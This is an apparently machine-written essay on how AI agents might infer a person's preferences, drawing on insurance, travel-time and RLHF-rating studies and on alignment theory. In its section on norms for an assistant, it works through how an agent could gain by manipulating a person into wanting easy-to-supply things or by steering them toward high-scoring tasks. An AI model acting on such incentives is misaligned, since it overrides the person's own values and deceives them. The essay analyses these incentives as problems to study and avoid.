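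| Prescription drugs | $181 | $249 | 66% |
| Dental | $96 | $45 | 70% |
| Short-term disability | $165 | $140 | 67% |
| Long-term disability | $152 | $17 | 69% |

The average Alcoa employee who bought the safest health plan paid 72 cents for each dollar of expected benefit. For long-term disability cover, the price was about $9 per dollar, although the $17 estimate of expected benefit is too low because the claims data stop after about two years. The riskiest health plan was chosen by 17% of employees, who may have liked risk, expected a healthy year, or wanted the $1,250 a year that Alcoa put into a tax-free medical account for anyone on that plan.

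In their second test, the researchers checked whether one level of risk aversion could explain all six of an employee's choices. For each choice, they calculated the range of risk aversion that would make the chosen option the best one. For about 30% of employees, all six ranges overlapped, so a single level could explain every choice.

That figure is generous, because the model lets the expected costs in each domain be scaled up or down:

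value of an option = average of u(wealth − λ × out-of-pocket cost − premium)

Here u is the employee's utility function, and the average runs over the costs that similar employees actually had. Employees expect those costs correctly if λ is 1, and act as if the costs would be half as large if it is 0.5. Each domain has its own λ, the same for every employee, and the researchers picked the values that let the most people pass. The best value was 0.52 for health insurance and 1.49 for dental. The λs absorb any shift that everyone shares, so the 30% figure still mostly concerns how people rank against one another.

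The version of the test that matters to an agent fixes every λ at 1, so the same level of caution has to explain the actual amounts. Only 5.3% of employees passed according to the paper's text, or 8% according to its table. About 5% had picked the safest option in all six domains, and hardly anyone else passed. Those employees pass automatically, because enough risk aversion can explain any amount of insurance.

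Much of the mismatch is between insurance and investment choices. Letting λ vary for the retirement account alone raised the share back to 28%. But the insurance choices don't fit together well either. With every λ set to 1, 31% of employees passed on the five insurance domains, including the 26% of all employees who always chose the safest cover. Among employees who accepted any extra risk, only about 7% passed.

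Einav and colleagues put little weight on these stricter results. Their model assumes that employees in the same group face the same risks, so an employee who knows they are unusually healthy can fail the test even if their preferences are stable. The results for different groups of employees also conflict. Higher earners showed a slightly closer link between their choices of health insurance and retirement funds, which the researchers took as a possible sign that financially sophisticated people are more consistent. Yet only 21% of higher earners passed the 30% version of the second test, compared with 40% of lower earners.

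A company that runs agents for millions of people could estimate the λs from its users and apply them when it moves from one person's insurance to their investments. An agent that sees only one person's accounts can't estimate them, because it doesn't know which differences between domains are common to everyone.

### Home and car deductibles

Insurance and retirement savings are different decisions, so comparing two similar decisions might be a fairer test. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) used the deductibles that households chose for both their cars and their homes to test directly whether their level of risk aversion was the same in each case. Their model assumes that households know how often they are likely to claim and that claims arrive at random. They rejected the hypothesis of stable risk preferences, and many households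 seemed more risk averse about their homes than about their cars.

An invented household shows how such a test works. Suppose it makes m claims a year on average, and its utility function has constant absolute risk aversion r, so its dislike of a gamble doesn't depend on its wealth. The most it should pay per year to cut a deductible from D to d is:

m × (e^(rD) − e^(rd)) ÷ r

When r is close to zero, this is just the expected saving, m × (D − d).

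A household averages 0.1 car claims a year and refuses to pay $30 to cut its car deductible from $500 to $250. The lower deductible would save it $25 a year on average, so refusing means the household is at most mildly risk averse, with a coefficient of risk aversion (r) below about 0.000485. The same household averages 0.05 home claims a year. With r below that limit, it should pay at most $36 to cut its home deductible from $1,000 to $500, but it pays $40. No single level of risk aversion explains both choices.

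If the household expects 0.06 home claims a year instead of 0.05, the limit rises to $43 and the contradiction disappears. It also disappears if the household knows the true rate but gives small probabilities extra weight when deciding. In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) used a broader model that allows for several alternatives to expected utility. They assumed that each household's preferences were stable across three kinds of insurance and worked out what its deductible choices implied about the rest of the model. A household that looks inconsistent under one model may therefore look consistent under another, and its choices alone may not show which model is right.

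Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, again compared households with one another, using their choices of three property deductibles and two limits on liability cover. The ranking of households was stable across choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this. The added cover at Alcoa was worth similar amounts in most domains, so the correlations there may be higher than an agent would find between, say, a dental plan and a mortgage.

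### What people pay to save an hour

Ride-hailing apps quote a price and a waiting time together, which makes them useful for measuring the dollar value of an hour. Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Time in the United States*, analyzed experiments in which Lyft randomly varied both for 3.7 million customers in 13 cities. A 1% higher price reduced ride requests by about 0.59%, and a 1% longer wait reduced them by about 0.043%. The University of Chicago's *For Lyft users, time is money* gives the average price as $13.83 and the average wait as 3.08 minutes. An hour is therefore worth roughly:

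(0.043 ÷ 0.59) × ($13.83 ÷ 3.08 minutes) × 60 minutes = $19.60

The study's own estimate is $19.38, about three-quarters of the average after-tax wage. The value of time was 50% higher at commuting times than at other times, 20% higher downtown than in the suburbs, and 10% higher on weekdays than on weekends. Lyft didn't randomize when or where people traveled, so these gaps partly reflect different customers and don't show how much one person's value of time changes between Tuesday morning and Saturday afternoon.

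*Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) follows individual passengers using data from 1.9 million requests on Liftago, an app in Prague where nearby taxi drivers bid for each trip. Passengers see the bids side by side, and a driver who is farther away may be cheaper. The app also recorded the bids that passengers turned down, so the researchers knew what each person had given up.

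Passengers valued an hour at $13.21 on average, and the top quarter valued it about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter. The value varied with the time of day and the neighborhood, but most of the variation came from lasting differences between passengers. An agent that books taxis could therefore learn its principal's rate from past rides. This isn't evidence that the same rate applies when the agent hires cleaners or books flights.

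Even on a single road, a price per hour saved can be misleading. *The Value of Urgency* (Bento, Roth and Waxman, 2024) studies toll lanes in Los Angeles, where the same drivers appear repeatedly in different traffic. It attributes 87% of drivers' willingness to pay to urgency, such as the penalty for arriving late, which doesn't grow with the number of minutes saved.

A driver might pay $3.50 to be on time plus 13 cents for each minute saved. Saving 4 minutes would then be worth $4.02, or about $60 an hour, while saving 12 minutes would be worth $5.06, or about $25 an hour. An agent that divided dollars by hours would infer two different values of time from this one consistent preference. The same effect could also explain some of the difference between what a person will pay to save an hour with a direct flight and with a cleaner.

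These field estimates don't settle whether a person has one general price of time. The Lyft study mainly compares groups, and the studies in Prague and Los Angeles follow individuals within one kind of travel. Researchers would need to observe what the same person pays to save an hour on the road, in a queue and at home.

### Preferences mixed with beliefs, habits and menus

Repeated choices can look like a stable preference when the person has done nothing. At Alcoa, employees' health plan choices in 2004 and 2005 correlated 0.85 to 0.9, which Einav and colleagues attribute to inertia, because the menu hadn't changed. Between 2003 and 2004, when the company replaced the plans, the correlation was about 0.20. Some of the difference must come from the menu growing from three plans to five. Still, an agent that saw only the 2004 and 2005 choices would have been far too confident that employees'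 preferences were stable.

Defaults cause a similar problem. For about 11% of the employees, every insurance choice matched what they would or might have received by not choosing. Leaving these employees out barely changed the correlations, so defaults probably don't explain the overall result. But the record for any one of these employees looks the same whether they compared the plans or ignored the form.

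Choices also depend on the options available. Employees who took the most generous dental plan got up to $2,000 of benefits a year, but some might have bought a plan that covered $5,000 if one had been offered. In the Lyft study, people near other forms of transport were more sensitive to waiting, presumably because they could take a train instead. An agent that saw only their ride receipts might conclude that they were unusually impatient.

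Beliefs are harder to separate from preferences, because people buy more insurance if they dislike risk or if they expect more claims. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows that choices from suitably varied menus can separate the two without claims data or the assumption that people's expectations are accurate. Under the deductible formula, for example, a household that expects twice as many claims will pay twice as much for every reduction in its deductible, while a more risk-averse household will pay disproportionately more to go from $1,000 to $500 than from $500 to zero. However, the method uses the choices of many people, and most people choose a home policy rarely and from a short list.

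An agent with access to someone's bank account and calendar would face all these problems at once. Suppose it sees six yearly payments for a car policy with a $250 deductible. The person may be cautious, may have had an accident before the records begin, or may have let the policy renew without opening the letter. A calendar can show that an expensive taxi came just before a flight, but not how likely the person thought they were to miss it.

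The agent can do better by giving more weight to choices made just after a price or menu changed, when the person was more likely to be paying attention. It can also ask what the person expected to happen. These steps matter most when the possible explanations for a choice call for opposite actions. If an employee who pays $152 a year for extra disability cover greatly overestimates the chance of needing it, the agent should explain the real odds and perhaps suggest dropping it. But the employee may know the odds and want the money to be there if they can never work again.

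## Theory of what choices reveal and what counts as a true preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who relies on behavior alone can't separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Looking at more of an employee's choices is therefore not enough to find out why the employee pays so much for disability cover.

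The proof divides a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The observer knows only the behavior, π, and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

p(R) = π

For any reward function at all, some planner makes this equation true.

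### Three employees with the same insurance

Suppose an employee can either buy the cover or decline it, and buys it every year. At least three explanations fit:

| Employee | Value of buying | Value of declining | How the employee chooses | What an agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Takes the better option | Renew the cover |
| Reversed | −1 | 1 | Takes the worse option | Cancel it |
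| No values | 0 | 0 | Buys regardless | Either |

The reversal works for more realistic explanations too. Let −p be a planner that treats any reward function the way p would treat its opposite. Applying −p to −R flips the sign twice, which gives p(R) again. So for every explanation of a person's behavior, there is another that fits the behavior equally well, in which the person wants the opposite and always acts against what they want.

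Asking the employee doesn't help, because answering is behavior too. The reversed employee would also pick the worse answer and say they want the cover.

An agent that renews the cover for the reversed employee gets −1 when it could have had 1, a loss of 2. If it flips a coin, it loses 1 on average, half as much, whether the employee is rational or reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the behavior makes its loss at least half of the worst possible one.

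### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Nobody believes the reversed employee exists, and scientists usually rule out far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this method doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Any explanation of a person's behavior has to contain that behavior, since applying p to R reproduces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than a description of what the person does. But a few extra lines of code can turn that description into an explanation. One way is to assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which describes someone who never makes a mistake. The explanations with reversed values and with no values are about as short.

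A sensible explanation needs more detail. If it includes anchoring, for example, it must specify how strongly an anchor affects this person, and why it affects the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such explanations are therefore longer than the crude ones, but they don't prove it. Even if the conjecture is wrong, a sensible explanation and its reversed version differ by only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

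A program's length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that makes the sensible explanation very short, but they would have to know that explanation first.

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behavior. An agent needs such assumptions too.

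### Assumptions that make inference possible

The most common assumption in machine learning is that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip at random. The chance of a choice c is then proportional to:

e^(β × U(c))

U is the value of the choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. Suppose an employee buys the cover in nine years out of ten, so the odds are 9 to 1. Then β times the difference in value between buying and declining is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. Requiring β to be positive rules out the reversed employee, who tends to pick what they value less. But the odds still don't show whether the employee cares a lot about the cover and chooses erratically, or cares less and chooses reliably.

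Under this assumption, a mistake the person makes every time looks like a preference. Someone who buys disability cover each year because they overestimate the risk is indistinguishable from someone who values the cover. A model can include known biases such as loss aversion, but it will treat any bias it leaves out as part of what the person wants.

Sometimes a much weaker assumption is enough. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a method by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who assume that people prefer more money to less and a better chance of winning to a worse one. Say the employee would rather win $100 if a randomly picked colleague becomes disabled this year than have a 5% chance of winning $100. The employee must then think the chance of disability is above 5%. If the true figure is 1%, the agent has found a mistaken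 belief and can work out what the employee would buy without it. This method can correct errors about facts, but it doesn't help when someone knows the facts and still answers differently under two wordings.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favor assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which psychologists call resource rationality. An employee who picks the most generous insurance plan without reading the prices may be saving an hour of work, which is reasonable if the extra premium is less than the hour is worth. An agent that makes this assumption can give more weight to decisions the person thought about for longer. But it has to estimate how much the person's time and attention are worth to them, and if the estimate is too high, any mistake will look like a sensible shortcut. Armstrong and Mindermann considered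 a related approach and thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out.

An observer could also look at how the person makes the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a strong hand while her opponent Bob plays very confidently. She may want to win and think her cards make that likely, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. But the observer would still have to know that a variable labeled as the chance of winning represents that chance. Nobody can yet read a human brain this way, and an agent that asks Alice for her reasons must still interpret her answer, which is also behavior.

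### Preferences discovered through practice

Some economists assume that people have true preferences and that practice reveals them. Charles Plott, whose experiments with David Grether had failed to eliminate preference reversals, called this the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott held that everyone has coherent preferences, but that biases can affect their choices when a task is unfamiliar. He thought that with enough experience and incentive, people make considered choices that reflect those preferences. An agent that accepted this hypothesis would give little weight to a person's first answer to a new kind of question and rely instead on answers they gave after more practice.

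Kahneman objected that Plott treated rational choices as if they needed no explanation and used psychology only to explain the exceptions. He compared this to studying accurate eyesight and optical illusions as separate subjects. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur to judge how far away things are. The error therefore shows that blur is also one of the cues they use when they judge distance correctly.

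Consistency after practice also needs an explanation. People don't always become consistent by discovering preferences they already had, since bids in the noise auctions run by Ariely and colleagues converged on levels that depended on an arbitrary anchor. Sugden also reports that he, Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer often found that violations of expected utility theory survived repeated practice with real incentives. Some market experiments did eliminate preference reversals, so practice may reveal existing preferences in certain tasks. An agent would need evidence about the task at hand before trusting the answers a person gives after practice.

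### Subtracting the errors

Economists who want to advise people on decisions they rarely repeat can't wait for practice to correct their errors. Many instead try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors, and treat that as the person's true preference. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's version, the errors come from limited attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control.

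Purification is easy to defend when people agree on what counts as an error. In some energy markets, suppliers sell identical energy under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same energy, so an agent could safely switch them to the cheapest tariff.

In an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and then considered selling it valued it at $7.12. Both groups could go home with a mug or with money, so the gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

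Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a formula for correcting survey answers. In their example, a physician is treating an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. The physician fits a model to those answers that includes loss aversion and distorted probabilities, then removes both and acts on the preferences that remain.

Suppose an operation has an even chance of adding four healthy years or taking away two, and the survey suggests that the patient counts a lost year 2.5 times as heavily as a gained one. The operation is then worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 2 = −0.5 to the patient. Without the loss aversion, it is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the physician would operate even though the patient's answers implied refusal. This corrects a bias if the patient's dread of losing years was a mistake, but it overrules the patient if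 they really cared more about keeping the years they had. An agent that makes decisions while its principal is busy would face the same problem.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside each person, whose preferences would appear without psychological interference. They find no psychological evidence for such an agent. Nor can we assume that slow, reflective thinking, which Kahneman calls System 2, could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself, though some economists might identify it with the inner agent. On Kahneman's account, System 2 evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and mainly supports it.

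Their best argument is a thought experiment about a cafeteria. Joe picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has all of Joe's feelings, but with perfect memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he can follow his inclination to take whichever is in front without making a reasoning error. In that case, even if all of Joe's errors were removed, his choice would still depend on which food is in front.

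A defender of purification could insist that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking whenever his reasons didn't determine one. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe doesn't already have this invented preference, so an agent can't discover it by studying him.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by separating two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purification that relies only on structural rationality doesn't need an inner rational agent, which answers the psychological objection. But an AI agent would still have to pick among several consistent sets of preferences, since always pricing the mug at $3.12 is as consistent as always pricing it at $7.12. Infante and colleagues acknowledged in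 *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize.

Kahneman offered a more modest defense in a 2015 email exchange with Sugden, which was that people often have views about when their choices best express their true selves, such as when they are calm or have had time to think. In an informal test he mentioned, people imagined losing either a theater ticket or the same amount in cash on the way to a show. Those who considered the lost ticket first often said they wouldn't buy another, but changed their minds after considering the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first decided to buy a ticket and kept to that decision. People seemed to accept that thinking of the loss as lost cash was better.

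In the epidemic problem, people were dumbfounded when they saw that they had given conflicting answers about lives saved and lives lost, and neither wording felt truer to them. Kahneman accepted that they had no true preference in this case. Sugden doubted that people think of their true selves as consistently as Kahneman supposed, and saw the disagreement as largely empirical. An agent could at least ask the person it serves which of two settings they would rather decide in, and allow "neither" as an answer.

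### Rankings that no condition overturns

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) treat choices themselves as guidance, without asking what people truly want, and keep only the parts of that guidance that don't conflict. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, under any ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation, such as the wording or an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand, that affects the choice but shouldn't matter to someone deciding on the person's behalf.

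The criterion never contradicts a choice the person has made in a situation the analyst counts as relevant, and its rankings are never circular. But it can leave very few options ranked against each other.

A respondent to the road-safety problem might choose program X at $55 million but give a matching answer of $40 million for its cost. The choice ranks X above Y and the matching answer ranks Y above X, so the criterion doesn't rank them. A ministry could conclude that this respondent supports paying up to $400,000 to prevent a casualty, the value implied by the matching answer. Between $400,000 and the $614,000 implied by the choice, the two answers conflict. Above $614,000, the criterion also gives no ranking until someone finds the price at which the respondent would stop choosing the safer program. The criterion would still favor program X over an identical program that cost $60 million,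 but a ministry would know that without a survey.

Gaps can also appear when an agent links comparisons. Bernheim and Rangel give an example in which a person unambiguously chooses a over b and b over c, but their criterion can't rank a and c, because the person takes c when only those two are available and a when all three are. So even if an agent knows the dollar prices a person puts on time and on health, it can't always work out how much of one the person would trade for the other.

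Much depends on which features of a choice count as ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red when another person picks it, so color belongs to the option. Handing over the decision does change when the choice is made and what number the chooser saw just before, so those features belong to the act of choosing and count as ancillary.

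This test suits agents well because their principals delegate decisions to them. A person might decline to pay $20 an hour to shorten a flight but pay $40 an hour for a cleaner. Scrubbing a bathroom and sitting on a plane are different experiences no matter who makes the booking, so under this test the two choices don't conflict. They also don't show whether the person would pay $30 to avoid an hour in a queue. If the agent instead treats all hours as the same good, the two choices conflict at every price between $20 and $40, so it still has no guidance about the queue.

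An agent can rank more options if it discards choices the person made while confused or manipulated. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, and warn that if the analysis covered every kind of inconsistency at once, choices might become nearly useless as guidance. But deciding which choices to discard requires the same judgments about error that preference purification does. Their criterion has the advantage of requiring the analyst to state those judgments openly.

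### Options that a person can't rank

A conflict between two choices doesn't mean that the person has ever compared the options carefully. Even after a great deal of thought, someone may be unable to rank a job near an ailing parent against a better one abroad. Philosophers use what they call the small-improvement argument to show that such a person isn't simply indifferent:

1. Neither job seems better to the person than the other.
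2. The job near the parent would be better with an extra $1,000 a year.
3. Even with the extra $1,000, it wouldn't seem better than the job abroad.

If the two jobs were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better job. A slight improvement doesn't, so they aren't equally good. An agent could run this test by improving one option slightly and asking the person again.

One objection is that the person may not know which job is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang replied in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that the same pattern appears when the person has little left to learn. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find neither better, and still not prefer a slightly improved coffee to the tea. John Broome suggests instead that "better" is vague in these cases, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair.

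Chang thinks such options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Her argument starts with a third job abroad, so dull and badly paid that it is clearly worse than the one near the parent, and improves it in small steps until it becomes the good job abroad. Chang argues that one small improvement can't turn two comparable jobs into incomparable ones. If so, the good job abroad is still comparable with the job near the parent, although neither is better and they aren't equal. Critics object that the argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

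The distinction affects what a person can reasonably do next. Chang argues that when options are on a par, the person can settle the matter by committing to one of them. Committing to staying near the parent gives them a new reason to stay. Commitment can create such a reason only when the person's other reasons don't settle the choice, so it can't justify a plainly worse option.

If Chang is right, no amount of data about the person would let an agent predict what they ought to choose, because the deciding reason doesn't exist until they commit. An agent that picked the job for them would also take away their chance to commit. Skeptics may think that commitment is just picking one option and then getting used to it. On either view, once the person has committed, the agent shouldn't keep presenting the jobs abroad as if nothing had changed.

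Many economists and AI researchers have treated incomplete preferences as irrational because they seem to expose people to exploitation. Suppose a person has a job offer near their parent that pays an extra $1,000 a year. They can't rank it against a job abroad, so they agree to swap. They also can't rank the job abroad against the job near their parent without the extra $1,000, so they swap again. They have lost $1,000 a year without going against a preference.

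Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to Elliott Thornley's reply that a person can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the job with the extra $1,000, they would refuse the same job without it. This rule requires a good memory of past offers, which an agent could supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, and by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

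### What a better-informed self would want

An agent could try to fill gaps in a person's preferences by working out what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This clearly helps when the person lacks a fact. Someone who accepts a job near their parent without knowing that the parent is about to move away would want the agent to tell them.

In other cases, the agent has to decide how to idealize the person. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that different ways of idealizing someone can produce different values, and that no procedure has special authority unless the person chooses to give it some. For example, an idealized version of the person who had spent a year caring for the parent might want to stay, while one who had spent a year in the job abroad might want to leave. Both would know more than the actual person does,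 but what they learned would also have changed them.

The person could ask their idealized selves which procedure to trust, but each self might recommend the procedure that produced it. The actual person's opinion may not settle the question either. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments about their own values and rationality can change with something as small as the order of questions.

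Carlsmith thinks reflection can still be useful. People can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose to trust some kinds of reflection more than others. But he thinks they can't keep deferring to a self they would become by reflecting, and that they partly have to create their values.

Different procedures for reflection may also agree more often than this example suggests. An agent could apply a version of Bernheim and Rangel's criterion and act only on conclusions that every reasonable procedure supports. This would probably settle questions about energy tariffs but leave the choice between the two jobs open.

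### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these problems are a reason to stop treating a person's preferences as what an AI system should ultimately satisfy. In their view, people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons. A person evaluates the options in several ways, such as by cost, kindness or health, weighs these evaluations against one another where possible, and then decides. An agent that learns only the final preference won't learn how the person would weigh the same values in other situations.

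They accept that learning a single numerical score for a person's preferences can work for groceries, travel plans and math homework, where people are usually willing to trade their values against each other. They argue that it fails for an assistant that works across a person's whole life, partly because the assistant would gain from changing the person.

Suppose an assistant earns a score for how well it satisfies each request, and typically gets 0.9 for scheduling meetings and 0.5 for career advice. If it maximizes its total score over time, it has an incentive to steer the person toward scheduling. To remove this incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant preferences that are complete within a task but don't rank one sequence of tasks above another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

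Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem with an agent that is unsure which preferences are genuine. Suppose serving a person's current tastes is worth 10. The agent could instead manipulate the person into wanting something very easy to supply, which would be worth 100 if the new taste counted as genuine, but only 8 by their current tastes. Even if the agent gives the new taste only a 5% chance of being genuine, manipulation has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6, which is more than the 10 from serving the person's current tastes.

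Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant would be uncertain about what the person wants and wouldn't assume that a preference in one area carries over to another. When the person faces a hard choice, it would help them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would let the person's values change but wouldn't manipulate them, and it would refuse to harm others on the person's behalf.

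Companies already train AI systems partly on agreed norms. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops this idea by proposing that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach through fair deliberation. When time or computing power is short, the systems would use methods that need less of either.

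The strongest reply in defense of preference-based alignment starts from a concession by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that an assistant must still learn the preferences of each person it serves. No norm for assistants specifies how many dollars a particular person would give up for an hour, so an agent that follows all of the norms still has to infer that person's preferences.

The norms also need interpreting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, but an agent has to decide when. If it refuses to book an expensive holiday because the person says they value thrift, it may be respecting their values or merely obstructing the person. The person's own preferences about how they want to be helped seem like the best guide, and a defender of preferences can include those in the target. The defender can also allow the target to be uncertain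 and incomplete, so that not every good has to be comparable with every other.

The remaining dispute is mostly about who has authority when a norm conflicts with a person's considered preference. The case for role-based norms is stronger on manipulation, because an agent can't justify its actions by a preference it created for its own convenience. These norms also give sensible guidance on the choice between the two jobs, where the agent can explain the options and leave the decision open.

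They offer less guidance on the many small choices an agent makes each week. If the agent can pay $30 to spare the person an hour in a queue but doesn't know whether they would want that, it has no neutral option. Doing nothing leaves the person to queue, and asking interrupts them over a small sum. How often someone wants to be interrupted like this is itself a preference that varies from person to person.

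## Tests of AI systems that predict a person's preferences

An agent deciding whether to pay $30 to spare someone an hour in a queue could try to predict what that person would choose. If it has seen them make decisions about queues before, it just needs to predict another choice of the same kind. If it has only seen them book flights and hire cleaners, it has to apply what it learned to a new kind of choice. More ambitiously, it could look for a dollar value of an hour that the person would accept as their own after thinking about it. Researchers have tested AI systems mostly on familiar kinds of choice.

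### Ratings that may not reflect a preference

AI companies already train chatbots on people's stated preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the company trains the chatbot to earn high ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of these scores don't reflect preferences at all. They sort people's responses into four categories:

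- Non-attitudes: the person has no view and answers only because someone asked.
- Constructed preferences: the person forms a view while answering.
- Measurement artifacts: the answer reflects a problem with the task, such as an instruction the person misread.
- Genuine preferences: the person has a real attitude, though perhaps a weakly formed one.

To tell these apart, they suggest checking whether someone answers the same way at another time, when the question is reworded, when the options are reordered, and on other items about the same value. They ran the time and wording checks on two public datasets: PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, which contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a request to a chatbot is. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the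 PluriHarms pairs.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the two items were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. One person scored a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. In PluriHarms, one person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and an equivalent request, worded differently, at 0.

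The inconsistent raters also tended to judge requests as less harmful. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. According to the abstract, this filtering also moved average scores by more than 13 points. But in the analysis, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves rated similar requests, dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The scale may also explain some of the gap. Someone who scores every request 100 can't be inconsistent, so if many scores are near the top, harsh raters will look consistent whether or not they thought carefully.

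People can answer inconsistently and still have a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A. A person may also rank answers clearly but use the slider imprecisely, or score each answer relative to whatever else is on the screen. Whether the researchers call a response a non-attitude or a constructed preference depends mainly on whether they think the content gives anyone a reason to care. They think a greeting doesn't, but someone who found it friendly on Monday and useless on Tuesday had a real reaction both times.

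Consistency also doesn't prove that a preference exists. The prices people gave for unpleasant noise were orderly even though they were anchored. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" would pass all four checks while answering a different question from the one the company asked. Still, the checks are easy to run. An agent could repeat a few old questions in new words and avoid fitting precise weights to answers that change by half the scale.

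### Imitating a person's survey answers

A digital twin is a language model that imitates one person, usually because its prompt contains that person's interview or past survey answers. The best-known study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). Its first version used GPT-4o, and a revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

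An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. They repeated the survey and games two weeks later. The researchers withheld the answers they wanted to predict and removed questions that overlapped too much with the interview.

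| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common survey answer, or average game choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Claude with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with the same inputs | 75.2% | 0.24 |
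| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The best Claude version closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the person's own consistency on a retest. This is more informative than a common measure that divides the model's accuracy by the person's consistency. Claude scores 92% on that measure, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75% without using any information about the individual.

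A model's accuracy can also exceed a person's retest consistency. Suppose someone choosing between two answers gives one of them 75% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their answers on two occasions will match 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, but a model that always predicts their usual answer will be right 75% of the time. But people who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are.

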